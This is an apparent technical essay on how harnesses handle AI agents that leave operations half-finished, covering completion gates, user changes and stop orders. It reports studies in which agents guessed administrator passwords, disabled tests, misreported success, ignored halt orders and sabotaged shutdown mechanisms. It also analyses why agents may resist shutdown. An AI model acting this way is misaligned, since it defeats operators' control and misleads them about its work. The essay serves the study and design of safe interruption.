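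Another 252 runs removed the old technology but broke something. Only 28 passed everything, including an hour of attacks by each of six other agents. Stronger models have appeared since then, and a single failure among thousands of checks was enough to fail a run. Even so, a run that removes the old form before the new one works has done stage 5 too early, and on a live system that is worse than stopping at stage 3.

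*XStack* (2026) found a higher success rate on machine-learning projects, but agents still passed only 30 of 140 attempts, rising to 44 after a second phase in which they were told which experiment counted. The failures included both incomplete and incorrect work.

Other studies show the unfinished parts in more detail. *GhostAPI-V* (2026) gives an example from Flask, a Python web framework that changed how programs convert data to JSON. One faulty migration installs the new component but leaves an old setting in place, so it expands without contracting. Another removes the old setting without installing the new component. *ScarfBench* (2026) reports that agents migrating Java applications often left references to old modules and omitted configuration that the new framework needs.

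*Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) covers twelve migration sessions, in which agents correctly migrated 50 of 65 database operations in features of medium difficulty and 36 of 71 in the hardest. Two reviewers also judged 160 business rules and disagreed 11 times, mostly about rules that the agent had written but never connected to the rest of the program, or had made narrower than the original.

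Success rates can include code that nobody has run. An agent that moved database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL had 91.9% of its tasks accepted, according to *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026), but most had passed only checks that don't run the code. Sometimes people hold up a migration. *Hybrid LLM-Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (2026) uses a separate label for proposed changes that no developer had accepted or rejected at least two months later. Those repositories stay in the old form, so the company has to keep supporting both the old and new forms.

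An unfinished migration in a repository does no harm until someone deploys it, so none of these rates can be applied to live data. Kaya and colleagues' tests are closer to that case, although they used small models and only one of their tasks was a schema change. Of 739 trials in which an agent had caused damage, 123 ended without any report, nearly always because the agent had run out of turns. In another trial, an agent that had to raise some prices renamed the orders table to `orders_old` and never changed the name back. Every row was still there, but a shop that looked for its orders under the usual name would have found no table. The agent could have built the new table under a temporary name and swapped the two names in a single step at the end. The shop would then have kept working even if the agent had stopped before the swap.

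## When the agent stops early or the request changes

An agent can also leave an operation half-finished while it is still running, has turns left and has an accurate record of what it has done. It may declare the task finished too soon, hand the work back to the user or switch to another plan. The user may also change the request partway through. Recovery logs and leases help little in these cases because nothing has crashed and no worker has gone missing.

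### Stopping too soon

*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) gave agents an empty folder and a requirements document and asked them to write a complete Python library without further help. The table shows how often three models ended the run within 100 turns across 104 tasks, and how often they never ended it because they stopped to wait for a reply or ran out of time.

| Model | Ended the run within 100 turns | Never ended the run | Average share of tests passed |
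|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% | 37.0% |

GPT-5 tended to build part of the library and then wait for the user to confirm that it should continue. Waiting is reasonable in a conversation, but an agent that waits after step 2 of the billing move leaves the customer with £400 until somebody answers. Qwen3-Thinking was more likely to report that it had finished, perhaps because it had concluded in its reasoning that the code worked and so didn't test it.

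These models are now old, and a run of fewer than 100 turns isn't necessarily unfinished. Persistence wasn't enough to produce working libraries either. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never stopped early, but its libraries failed 63% of the tests on average.

### Carrying on too long

In October 2026, a larger study found the opposite fault far more often. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 102 solvable repair tasks and added obstacles, such as a read-only folder or a sandbox that fails twice and then recovers. For each obstacle that doesn't clear by itself, they identified the step at which the agent had seen enough to recognise it. They call it a premature handoff when an agent gives up before that step, or before retrying a temporary fault, and over-persistence when an agent carries on although the obstacle needs outside help. Eight models made 19,371 runs, each with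 a limit of 80 steps.

When only outside help could remove the obstacle, agents gave up too early in 1.3% of runs. In nearly all the others, they had enough evidence to stop after seven or eight steps but made another 39 tool calls on average. Some guessed administrator passwords, tried to read protected credentials or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Gemini 3.5 Flash made such unsafe requests in 18% of these runs. Every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

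They then repeated the runs with an extra tool for handing the task to a person, and instructions on when to use it:

| Runs that needed outside help | Without the handoff tool | With the handoff tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls after the agent had enough evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that used all 80 steps | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after that point | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The tool also caused some premature handoffs. In ten runs, an agent called for help without changing any code, although the sandbox would have worked on the third attempt. Nine of these runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

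Chen and colleagues used a model to judge the handoffs. By its ratings, nearly all of them described the obstacle fully, but 35.7% didn't fully describe what the agent had already done and checked, which is the most important part when an operation is half-finished. A clerk who reads only that the old billing service refuses the agent's requests doesn't know that the customer already has £200 in the new one. The harness should therefore attach the list of completed steps from its own log.

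Agents also carry on after they have succeeded. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the code after every step of an agent's run and later tested each version. In their main tests, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in successful runs came after the first correct version. The newer Claude Haiku 5.5 had a correct version after a median of 9 steps and then worked for another 10. Much of the extra work was sensible, since the agents couldn't see the final tests and spent about half or more of the extra steps checking their work. But in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent later broke it and ended with a wrong one. On a live system, extra steps can also have side effects, so a lock-in should end as soon as the operation is in a safe state.

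### How a completion gate works

Claude Code has a mechanism for this called a Stop hook. A hook is a check that the user or the user's company writes and that Claude Code runs at a fixed point. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the Stop hook works as follows:

1. The agent finishes its response, which would normally end its turn.
2. Claude Code runs the hook and gives it the agent's last message, a list of background tasks and a flag called `stop_hook_active`, which is false at first.
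3. If the hook raises no objection, the turn ends.
4. If the hook blocks, it has to supply a reason, which Claude Code gives the agent as its next instruction.
5. The agent continues. When it next tries to finish, the hook runs again with the flag set to true.

For the billing move, the hook could be a short script:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
state=$(check-move 17)   # asks both billing services and reads the outbox
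case "$state" in
  complete|undone|handed-over) exit 0 ;;
esac
echo "Move 17 is still open ($state). Finish it, undo it or hand it over." >&2
exit 2
```

`check-move` stands for a program the company has to write. Exit code 2 prevents the agent from stopping, and the line before it contains the reason the agent receives.

A gate like this could trap an agent forever if the agent can't satisfy it. Claude Code therefore ends the turn after the hook has blocked eight times in a row. The count resets whenever the agent calls a tool, so an agent that checks a balance before each attempt to stop never reaches the limit. Anthropic also advises hook authors to read the flag and let the agent stop if it is true. This prevents a loop but gives the agent only one reminder. A billing agent that wrongly insists the move is complete could then stop at the second attempt, with the customer still holding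 £400. It is better for the hook to count refusals in the move's own record and, after five, say, freeze the move, call a person and let the agent stop.

The gate also doesn't run when the user interrupts the agent, and an error from the model provider triggers a different hook that can't block anything. A Stop hook that crashes normally doesn't block either, although Anthropic describes a setting that makes a failed hook block. Because the gate runs after every response, it would send back an agent that stops in the middle of the move to ask the user a necessary question. The hook can avoid sending back an agent that is only waiting for other work to finish by checking the list of background tasks.

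An agent that drops one plan for another may not reach the gate, because it doesn't try to end its run. Grigorev's agent switched without pausing from deleting duplicates to destroying everything. A different hook, which runs before each tool call, can cover this case. While move 17 is open, it could block any call that starts another customer's move or deletes an account out of order.

OpenAI's *Hooks* describes a Stop hook for Codex, its coding agent. Eternal's *stop continuation & stop_hook_active mechanics* (2026), a change to the Codex code, includes a demonstration hook that blocks the agent from stopping once, then lets it stop when the `stop_hook_active` flag is set. Unless an administrator manages the hook, Codex skips it until the user has reviewed its definition, and skips it again if that definition changes. If a company uses such a hook to run its billing script and changes the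 command, Codex therefore skips the hook until the user approves the new definition.

The code editor Cursor has a similar hook. According to *Let a `stop` hook run end-of-turn work*, a feature request by one of its users, the hook can only respond with a message that Cursor submits as a new user turn. This could be risky if the user has just cancelled the move, because the agent may mistake the gate's "finish the move" for a newer instruction from the user and carry on.

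### What the gate should test

A Stop hook in Claude Code can also use a model to judge whether the agent has finished. The simpler version calls the model once with only the hook's input. Anthropic recommends it when that input is enough to decide. The other version, which is still experimental, starts a second agent that can open files and run commands to check the actual state.

The simple version is unsuitable for the billing move. The most informative part of the hook's input is the agent's last message, so the judge would mostly be assessing the agent's own report. In Li's tests, agents usually reported success even after duplicating an action. A judge that reads "the customer has been moved" cannot detect the second £200. The gate should get the two balances from the billing services and confirm from the mail provider's records that the email went out.

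A fixed program is also better than a second agent when the final state is easy to define, as it is here. It takes almost no compute and gives the same answer every time. A model is more useful when nobody can define "finished" in advance, as in a long piece of research. The single-call judge can also report that the condition is impossible to meet, in which case Claude Code lets the turn end. A script needs its own code to handle that case.

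Tests can miss unfinished work as well. Anthropic gives an example of a hook that lets an agent mark a task as completed only if the project's tests pass. Some of the unfinished migrations that Hong and colleagues found passed every test because the old code was still in use, so such a hook would have let agents mark them as completed.

### What gates gain and cost

Chen and colleagues came closest to measuring such a gate. One of their models, the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder, rarely used the handoff tool. They added a program to the harness that detected telling combinations of errors, such as a refused edit followed by a refused change of permissions. It then reminded the agent to consider what work it could still do and offered a partly completed handoff form. On 102 new tasks, handoffs rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of the runs that needed outside help. Each accepted handoff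 removed the obstacle, and the share of these runs that ended with a successful repair rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. On tasks without obstacles, the success rate hardly changed (50.3% without the program and 49.0% with it).

This shows that a harness can change how a reluctant model ends its work without disturbing ordinary tasks. But the program prompted the agent to stop during the run, whereas a completion gate prompts it to continue when it is about to finish, so the figures don't show how many half-finished operations a gate would save.

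A rough calculation suggests that a gate is worth having. Suppose agents leave 3% of 10,000 billing moves half-finished, the gate detects all 300, and the agents then resolve 80% of them. The gate saves 240 moves. Suppose it also wrongly refuses 1% of the 9,700 finished moves, and the extra work damages 8% of those, the highest rate that Cim and colleagues found for code. That damages about eight moves. The gate would have to refuse about 31% of finished moves before it damaged as many as it saved (240 ÷ (9,700 × 0.08)). The 80% figure is optimistic, because an agent that has misunderstood the task may not resolve anything when it has to continue. Each refusal also requires at least one more call to the model.

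### When the user changes the request

In InterruptBench, Zou and colleagues changed the goal while agents were working on 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. The change normally came 60% of the way through the agent's original run. It was an addition to the request, a revision that corrected a mistake, or a retraction that dropped a detail.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best on additions, and the other five models reached the updated goal in between 23% and 44% of tasks. Agents made most of their progress within about ten actions of the change and little afterwards. Receiving the update mattered most for revisions. Most models almost always failed without the correction, while Opus succeeded in more than half of the tasks when it received the correction. Agents often succeeded without receiving a retraction, so the message mainly shortened the work.

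Success also generally rose with the number of messages. Opus's success rate went from 5% with no messages to 42% with three. Each message contained information that the agent needed for the right answer, so the increase doesn't mean that interruptions help. In the runs without interruptions, the agent received only the original request, so the comparison doesn't show how much better an agent would do with the complete request from the start.

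In one failed run, an agent was comparing walking and driving times on a map when the user changed the starting point. The agent left the old starting point in the route form and reported times for the wrong journey. A billing agent could make the same mistake if the user corrects a customer's email address while the email is waiting in the outbox. The agent may acknowledge the correction but leave the old address in the queued message. The harness should therefore have the agent check every staged effect against the new request before commit.

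### What the completed steps still allow

None of the changes in InterruptBench required the agent to undo anything. For changes that do, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, argue that the agent's earlier actions set the limit on what it can still revise, however capable the model is. They divide actions into four classes:

| Class | What the action did | Cost if it conflicts with the new request |
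|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changed nothing outside the agent | None |
| Reversible | Made a change that the agent can exactly undo | Usually small |
| Compensable | Made a change that a further action can make acceptable | Unavoidable |
| Irreversible | Made a change that nothing can make acceptable, or only at a prohibitive cost | The agent can't fully meet the new request |

The paper uses "idempotent" more narrowly than usual, for actions that only read. The costs follow from the definitions, so the argument is hard to dispute. In practice, it means that a company that wants agents to cope with changes should offer more ways to undo things and have agents do irreversible steps last.

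Zhai and colleagues also measure how revisable a task is by the share of its tools that are read-only or reversible. This measure ignores the order of the steps. If steps 1 to 3 of the billing move count as reversible, the share is 0.6. It would still be 0.6 if the agent sent the email first, even though a change of mind would then be awkward from the start.

When a new request arrives, the method finds the agent's first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the request. It undoes or compensates for everything from that action onwards, removes those actions from the agent's context and lets the agent replan the rest. Restarting there takes the least effort to undo and wastes the least work, as long as going further back never reduces either.

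They tested the method with DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tasks such as planning an event. Another model rated the results from 1 to 5:

| Response to the change | Quality | Earlier actions discarded |
|---|---|---|
| None needed, because the agent knew the final request from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Undo from the first conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Add the new request and carry on | 2.78 | 0 |
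| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 |

Undoing from the first conflict was about as good as starting again and discarded far less work. But its lead over carrying on was modest, and shrank to 0.18 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.03 with GPT-4o-mini. When the user cancelled a requirement, it scored 2.94, compared with 3.46 for starting again. The evidence for the method is therefore weaker than the argument about costs, which doesn't depend on these tests.

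### A change of mind after step 3 and after step 4

Suppose the agent has just set the old balance to zero when the user writes, "Leave this customer on the old service after all." The new account holds £200, and nobody has emailed the customer. If the agent had crashed at this point instead, it should roll forward by default, because the user would still want the move. But the user no longer wants the move and the agent can still undo all three steps, so it should roll back.

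The agent should first withdraw the money from the new account, then pay the same amount into the old one, and finally close the new account. In this order, the customer can't spend the same money twice. If the customer has already spent £50 from the new account, the agent moves the remaining £150, and the total is still right.

Zhai and colleagues' method could go wrong here, because it searches only for compensable and irreversible actions. If the harness has labelled all three steps as reversible, the search finds no conflict and undoes nothing. The agent then has to notice by itself that the £200 is in the wrong place. If the harness has labelled the credit as compensable, because a withdrawal leaves two entries in the ledger, the method undoes steps 2 and 3 but leaves an empty account open in the new service. Their tests couldn't reveal this problem, because every change they tested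 conflicted with a compensable action. When a user cancels a whole operation, the harness should treat every step that changed something as a conflict.

Suppose the same message arrives after step 4. Zhai and colleagues would class the email as compensable, with a correction as the compensating action. But a correction doesn't restore the earlier state, because the customer may already have acted on the first email, for example by redirecting a regular payment to the new account. The email was the point of no return, so the agent can no longer undo this move.

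The agent shouldn't delete the old account either, since that would make the user's new wish much harder to fulfil. It should hold back step 5, tell the user that the customer has received the email, and ask whether to finish the move or start a new one in the opposite direction. To move the customer back, the agent would withdraw the money, pay it into the old account, close the new account and send an email explaining the reversal. If the user chooses this, the harness should close the record of the first move and open the record of the second in one database transaction. Otherwise a crash between the two could leave the customer in the wrong service with no open record for anybody to find.

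Staging avoids most of this trouble. If the harness holds the email and the deletion until commit, it can still discard both when a user objects after the agent's fourth call. Once step 5 has actually run, the best remedy may be to open a new account in the old service, without the customer's history.

### Pressing on with a bad plan

A gate that keeps an agent working could make it continue with a plan it was right to abandon. Suppose a payment dispute has frozen the old account, so step 3 can't succeed. A gate that accepts only a completed move keeps sending the agent back with the message that the old balance is still £200. The agents that Chen and colleagues studied guessed passwords and disabled tests in similar situations, even without a gate to keep them working.

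This is a good objection to a gate that demands completion. The remedy is to accept a completed rollback just as readily, and to accept a proper handover when the agent can neither finish nor undo the work:

| What the gate finds | Response |
|---|---|
| £200 in the new service, email sent, old account deleted | Let the agent go |
| £200 in the old service, no new account, no email sent or queued | Let the agent go |
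| Both accounts open, no email sent | Send the agent back to finish or undo the move |
| Email sent, old account still open | Send the agent back to finish the move or hand it over |
| A named person has accepted the open move and the list of completed steps | Let the agent go |

When the account is frozen, the agent undoes the first two steps and leaves. The gate prevents the £400 state without requiring the agent to get past the freeze.

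The gate's message should list every acceptable way to end the operation. In the runs without the handoff tool, agents could end honestly by marking their work as unverified, yet a third of those that needed help used up all their steps. Adding the tool, with instructions making clear that they could stop without finishing, changed that for most models. "Finish it, undo it or hand it over" is therefore a better message than "the move is incomplete".

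If undoing the move is easy, an agent may do it at the first difficulty, much as GPT-5.6 Terra called for help before a third attempt. Before the email, this is the less harmful mistake, because the customer still has £200 in a working account and somebody can try the move again later. The company should still count the rollbacks, or it may not notice that its agents are undoing moves they could have finished.

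The objection still partly applies after the email, when the agent can no longer roll back. If the agent discovers only then that it has moved the wrong customer, finishing would also delete that customer's old account. The balances alone don't reveal this mistake, so the gate should also check the customer's identity against the original request. If they don't match, the gate should stop prompting the agent to finish and require a handover.

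## When someone orders the agent to stop midway

A completion gate must let the agent stop as soon as a person orders it to. The person may have noticed that the agent is moving the wrong customers or that an attacker has taken it over, and people can't control an agent that has to satisfy a gate before it stops. But the order can arrive partway through a move. Suppose 50 agents are each moving a customer, and every step takes one second. If an operator kills them all at once, about ten will still be on the first step, and the other 40 will leave a half-finished move behind. About ten of those 40 will have credited the new account without setting the old balance to zero, leaving those customers with £400 each.

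People must be able to stop an agent at any moment, even when stopping does the most harm. Engineers who build machines and factories have dealt with this conflict for decades.

### Stop categories and sequenced shutdown

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Each has a rough counterpart for agents:

| Category | What the machine does | Counterpart for an agent |
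|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses its power immediately | Kill the process and revoke its access |
| 1 | Stops under control, then loses its power | Let the software clean up, then kill it |
| 2 | Stops under control and keeps its power | Pause the agent with its context and access intact |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 1 exists because cutting the power immediately isn't always the fastest way to stop a machine. A heavy saw blade with an electric brake, for example, stops sooner if the brake keeps its power until the blade is still.

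In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the law professor Oren Perez compares AI agents with machines such as escalators. He explains that an escalator has a gentle stop for ordinary use, which brings it to rest within 60 inches, and an emergency button that stops it at once and can injure riders. Anyone may press the button, because in an emergency doing so is nearly always safer than letting the escalator run.

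A chemical plant needs what Perez calls a sequenced shutdown, because stopping it is "no longer presumptively safe". The plant controls heat, pressure and reacting chemicals, and an abrupt halt can cause an explosion or a toxic leak. Trained operators therefore shut it down in a fixed order. A separate system of sensors and valves takes over if, say, the pressure passes a limit, and engineers often design it so that a loss of power also moves the plant towards a safe state. Under US workplace law, a court that halts an operation because of imminent danger must still allow the operator to shut down "in a safe and orderly manner".

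An agent can leave scheduled tasks and sent instructions behind, and Perez argues that a clean stop has to close each one. Whether it is safe to kill an agent therefore depends on the systems it was changing. A database that rolls back an open transaction when the connection drops is like the well-designed plant, because losing the agent returns the data to a safe state. Two separate billing services don't roll back this way, so killing the agent after step 2 leaves the £400 where it is.

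### What laws and developers require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to have a stop button or similar procedure "that allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state". A process killed while a customer has £400 has hardly halted in a safe state, so the wording seems to require more than a kill switch. But Perez points out that the Act doesn't specify what a safe state is, who may order the stop or on what evidence.

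Other rules are even vaguer. Perez examined forty AI governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume.

More practical guidance comes from the 2026 Singapore Consensus, in which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries set out priorities for AI safety research. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) define interruptibility as the ability of human operators to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, without the agent being able to tamper with the controls. They divide the work in three:

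- The agent's developer builds the stop outside the agent's reasoning, with milder options such as slowing the agent down or isolating it.
- The company using the agent decides when to intervene.
- Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs is responsible for reversing its effects when necessary, as well as for halting it.

The last point matters most for half-finished operations because it makes someone other than the agent responsible for the clean-up. But no environment can unsend the email in step 4, so "at any point" is too strong unless the system holds back steps that can't be reversed.

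Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models ranks human control above finishing a task. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the values the company wants its models to have, advises the model to raise concerns before a task instead of abandoning it midway. That advice applies when the agent itself has doubts. When people want to stop the model, Anthropic considers it crucial that they can, and wants the model to give this kind of safety priority even over its ethical judgement. So an agent should voice any doubts about a customer's identity before step 1, but should stop if it is ordered to after step 2.

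The abortable plan, an older idea from alignment research, deals with the problem before the plan starts. Eliezer Yudkowsky described it on the website Arbital as a plan that the AI can undo or switch to a state with little further impact. His example was tiny self-copying machines. Switching off the AI that built them would not be enough, so they would need a quiet self-destruct option that also reached every copy.

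The idea gives a test for ordinary work. Before the agent begins, somebody should be able to say what would happen if a stop order came after each step. The billing move passes up to step 3, as long as something is ready to take the £200 back. It fails at step 4, which is one more reason to stage the email. The test can rule out a plan in advance because one of the plan's intermediate states has no acceptable way out, whereas a saga lists compensating actions for use after a failure.

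### Cancelling, terminating and deferring

Software that runs long jobs usually offers two ways to end one. In Temporal, a widely used workflow engine, cancelling a workflow sends it a request, and the workflow's code can respond by running its compensating actions. Terminating the workflow ends it immediately, without running any more of its code. Unix-like operating systems similarly have SIGTERM, a signal that a program can catch in order to clean up, and SIGKILL, which it can't catch. Kubernetes sends SIGTERM first, waits 30 seconds by default, and then sends SIGKILL. This is a category 1 stop with a time limit. It suits agents too, because the software gets a chance to clean up but still stops if it doesn't respond in time.

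A request to cancel may have no effect. A2A, a protocol agents use to give each other tasks, does not guarantee that a cancellation will succeed. The Model Context Protocol lets the receiving program ignore a cancellation in some cases, such as when the request can't be cancelled. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that passes cancellations on to the tools that support them and records an outcome for every call that starts. However, an outcome of "cancelled" may only mean that the harness stopped waiting for a reply.

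Some pairs of steps are dangerous to separate, and software can protect them by making a stop order wait. Programmers call this deferred cancellation. For the billing move, a company could combine steps 2 and 3 into one tool:

```python
def move_balance(move):
    with defer_stop(limit=10):   # a stop order waits, for at most 10 seconds
        new_billing.credit(move.customer, 200, key=move.credit_key)
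        old_billing.set_to_zero(move.customer, expected=200)
```

`defer_stop` is a placeholder for a function the company would have to write. If a stop order arrives during the credit, the program sets the old balance to zero and then stops, about a second later. In the example with 50 agents, an ordinary stop would then leave nobody with £400, provided both services answered in time.

The protected section has to be short and must not contain a call to the model. An agent that could reason inside it could also stay there, and people would lose the ability to stop it. The time limit has to be strict for the same reason. If the old service hasn't answered after ten seconds, the program should stop anyway and leave an open record of the move. Deferring the stop makes the £400 state rarer, but it doesn't protect against SIGKILL or a power cut, so the program still needs a way to resolve that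 state.

### What happens after the stop order

A command can keep running after the user tells the agent to stop. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) reports a test of Crewroom, a harness that Joshi built. The agent started a 30-second command, and after four seconds Joshi pressed Ctrl-C, the usual keys for interrupting a program. The harness immediately reported the command as "aborted before completion", but in all three runs the command continued to the end and completed its side effect.

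When Joshi killed the whole harness instead, the command stopped too in all three runs. The gentler stop had worse results because the harness reported an ending but left the command running. In the billing move, a clean-up program that acted on such a report might close the case before the £200 credit arrived.

These results come from one private harness in one mode, but the remedies Joshi lists apply more widely. The harness can kill the command and every process it started. It should also check for a stop order before each tool call and each request to the model, and withdraw any open permission requests. Otherwise somebody who clicks "Allow" a minute later could run a step after the stop.

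In *Nexus* (2026), the company Nexilume Research measured the same problem in a system that runs agents across cloud servers and users' devices. The researchers cancelled a task after the third of its twelve stages, each of which added a line to a file. In twelve runs, the task's code checked for a cancellation before every stage, and it always stopped at three lines. In the other twelve, the code didn't check and wrote all twelve lines, eight or nine of them after the system had confirmed the cancellation. The system recorded all 24 tasks as cancelled and charged nobody for them. A confirmed cancellation therefore needs the same scrutiny as a report of success, and the evidence has to come from the service the agent was changing.

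The model itself may also carry on despite an order to stop. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, gave agents a routine check of a server and, after the first or second command, sent them an order to halt. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 40 trials. They never mentioned the order when it appeared in a command's output, and when it appeared as a message in the conversation, they mentioned it every time but still finished the check first. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the order only in a command's output, stopped in 16 of 20 trials.

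In Munirathinam's next test, a small program in the harness read every tool result and ended the run as soon as it found the order to stop. It stopped all 120 runs with six models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5. When the same models had to stop by themselves, they did in 28 of 120 runs, and 20 of those were by Gemini. The perfect score is unsurprising, since a model can't continue once the harness stops calling it. Most of the models are old, and current ones may obey more often, but a company doesn't need to rely on that when the harness can enforce the order.

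The server check only read information, so stopping halfway was harmless. Munirathinam's proposed rule for halts also covers riskier work. Under this rule, the agent must stop but may complete "only the minimal step needed to leave a safe state". After step 2 of the billing move, that could mean withdrawing the £200 from the new account or setting the old balance to zero. But setting the old balance to zero is also the next step of the plan the agent was told to stop. Because the rule leaves this choice to the agent, an agent inclined to finish the plan could use it to justify continuing.

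A stop order can also reach too few agents. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) tested a smart-home service in which a planning agent issued a faulty schedule and an assistant used it to control a lamp. When they blocked the schedule 15 seconds after the assistant had begun using it, 13 wrong lamp commands still went through, as many as when they did nothing. Blocking commands to every device prevented the errors but also stopped an unrelated agent that was working correctly. Their system records which agent has read what, so it could block the lamp commands and leave the unrelated agent alone. If the billing agent has asked a second agent to write to customers, an order to stop the move has to reach both.

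### A stop order after step 2

Suppose the new service has confirmed the £200 credit, and the operator presses stop before the agent sends its next request. A company can design its system to respond in three ways:

| | Kill at once | Run to the next safe point | Settle separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent still does | Nothing | Two steps to undo the move, or three to finish it | Nothing |
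| Who resolves the move | Whoever discovers it | The agent | A fixed program with its own access |
| What the customer can spend | £400 until somebody notices | £400 until the agent's next step succeeds | £200 as soon as the program has put a hold on the new account |
| If the agent caused the problem | It can do no further harm | It can do more harm | It can do no further harm |

Killing the agent at once fully obeys the order and needs no preparation. It is the right response if the agent is deleting accounts at random, because almost any state is better than the one the agent would create next. In an ordinary stop, killing the agent leaves a customer with £400, and perhaps nobody will know.

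An agent can make a controlled stop by running to the next safe point. This works well if the agent is competent and the operator only wants to pause for the night. But operators often stop an agent because they no longer trust it, and this design leaves the clean-up to that same agent. The agent also has to guess why it was told to stop. If the operator ordered the stop because the agent was moving the wrong customer, finishing the move would email that customer and delete the old account.

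Separate settlement combines an immediate stop for the agent with a controlled one for the operation:

1. The harness kills the agent and every process it has started. A gateway, through which all the agent's requests have to pass, withdraws its access at the same moment.
2. The harness marks the move as halted and adds the operator's name, the time and the reason.
3. A settlement program reads the list of completed steps and puts a hold on the new account. The customer can still spend the £200 in the old one, so the hold causes no inconvenience.
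4. The program resolves any request that has had no reply, by resending it with the same idempotency key or by asking the service.
5. Unless the operator chooses otherwise, the program withdraws the £200 and closes the new account.
6. It checks both services and tells the operator what it has done.

The mark in stage 2 has to distinguish a halt from a crash. Killing the agent ends its heartbeats, so another worker may take over when the lease expires. Rolling forward is the sensible default after a crash at this point, but after a halt it would complete the move that the operator had just stopped. Joshi describes a related bug in which a harness's crash marker survives a deliberate stop, so a restart resumes the work.

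The gateway in stage 1 has to handle a request that arrives at the same moment as the stop order. Zhan and colleagues' gateway checks an agent's permission under a lock just before it passes an action on, and a stop order has to take the same lock to withdraw that permission. The action therefore either goes out before the stop and is on record, or doesn't go out at all. *Nexus* reports six test runs in which the researchers revoked an agent's access after it had queued a permitted read. The read still went through, but the agent never got to write its file.

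Rolling back is the better default here because the operator's order is a reason to doubt the move, and undoing the move leaves the customer where they started. If the agent has already sent the email, the program should hold the deletion and ask a person to decide, as the agent should when a user changes the request that late.

### The agent's reasons to resist

The main argument for having a separate program settle interrupted operations is that it gives the agent no reason to resist a stop. An agent that knows stopping midway will leave a customer with the wrong balance has a good reason to finish first. It no longer has that reason if it knows a reliable program will correct the balance.

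A small calculation shows how far this goes. Measure the reason to resist as the value the agent places on a finished move, minus the average value it places on what will happen if it stops. Suppose the first agent cares about the customer and rates a finished move at 1, an undone move at 0 and a half-finished one at −10. The second agent cares only about finishing, so it rates both an undone and a half-finished move at 0. Settlement undoes the move in 98% of cases and fails in 2%:

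| | Reason to resist a kill | Reason to resist separate settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that cares about the customer | 1 − (−10) = 11 | 1 − (0.02 × −10) = 1.2 |
| Agent that cares only about finishing | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

Settlement removes most of the first agent's reason to resist but doesn't affect the second's. The experiments Perez reviews suggest that the second motive is real. In more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, Schlatter and colleagues found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task, in up to 97% of runs, even with explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. The trials took place in a sandbox, where an unfinished task hurt nobody, so concern for a customer can't explain the result. In a separate test with realistic, harmless scenarios, models resisted shutdown in only about 16% of cases. Perez also cautions that such experiments show what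 is possible rather than how often it happens.

If a settlement program always finished the move, the second agent would have no reason to resist the order either. But then the operator could stop the agent but not the move, which defeats the purpose of the order. If an agent insists on finishing and a person wants the work undone, no design can satisfy both.

Orseau and Armstrong showed that an agent trained with rewards can learn to avoid or seek interruptions. If developers gave an agent full reward for moves that the settlement program had finished, it could learn to start moves and then provoke a stop. If they gave it no reward for those moves, it could learn to avoid stops. Developers would probably do best to leave interrupted runs out of training, although the agent would then learn nothing from them.

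So the argument holds in a weaker form, because settlement removes the best justification for resisting but not every motive. The harness still has to enforce the stop. Settlement also helps with enforcement, because it provides infrastructure for shutting down safely. Benavoli and colleagues propose building agents that put obeying a shutdown order above every other goal. According to Perez, they concede that this works only if "the surrounding infrastructure can handle the resulting transition to a safe state".

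Settlement's effect on people may matter more than its effect on agents. An operator who knows that pressing stop will leave ten customers with £400 has a reason to wait. Perez cites an aviation finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to abandon all of them. Pilots have different reasons from billing clerks, but the figure shows that people don't always use a stop, even when they have a duty to. With settlement in place, stopping an agent does less harm, so the operator can act on a suspicion.

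### What separate settlement costs

Somebody has to write the settlement program in advance, and it can resolve only operations whose steps its author anticipated. That is realistic for a billing move that a company repeats 10,000 times, but not for an agent improvising repairs on a server. In the server case, the program can do little more than withdraw the agent's access, save the log and call a person, so the state stays unsafe until the person has dealt with it.

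The program also needs permission to move money, which makes it a target. Perez describes Triton, malware that investigators found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. It was designed to reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. A settlement program should therefore have narrower access than the agent. For the billing move, it needs to read balances, place holds, withdraw a credit that appears in the record, pay back an old balance and close an account that the same move opened. It doesn't need permission to delete old accounts or send emails, and without that permission even a compromised program couldn't carry out the irreversible steps.

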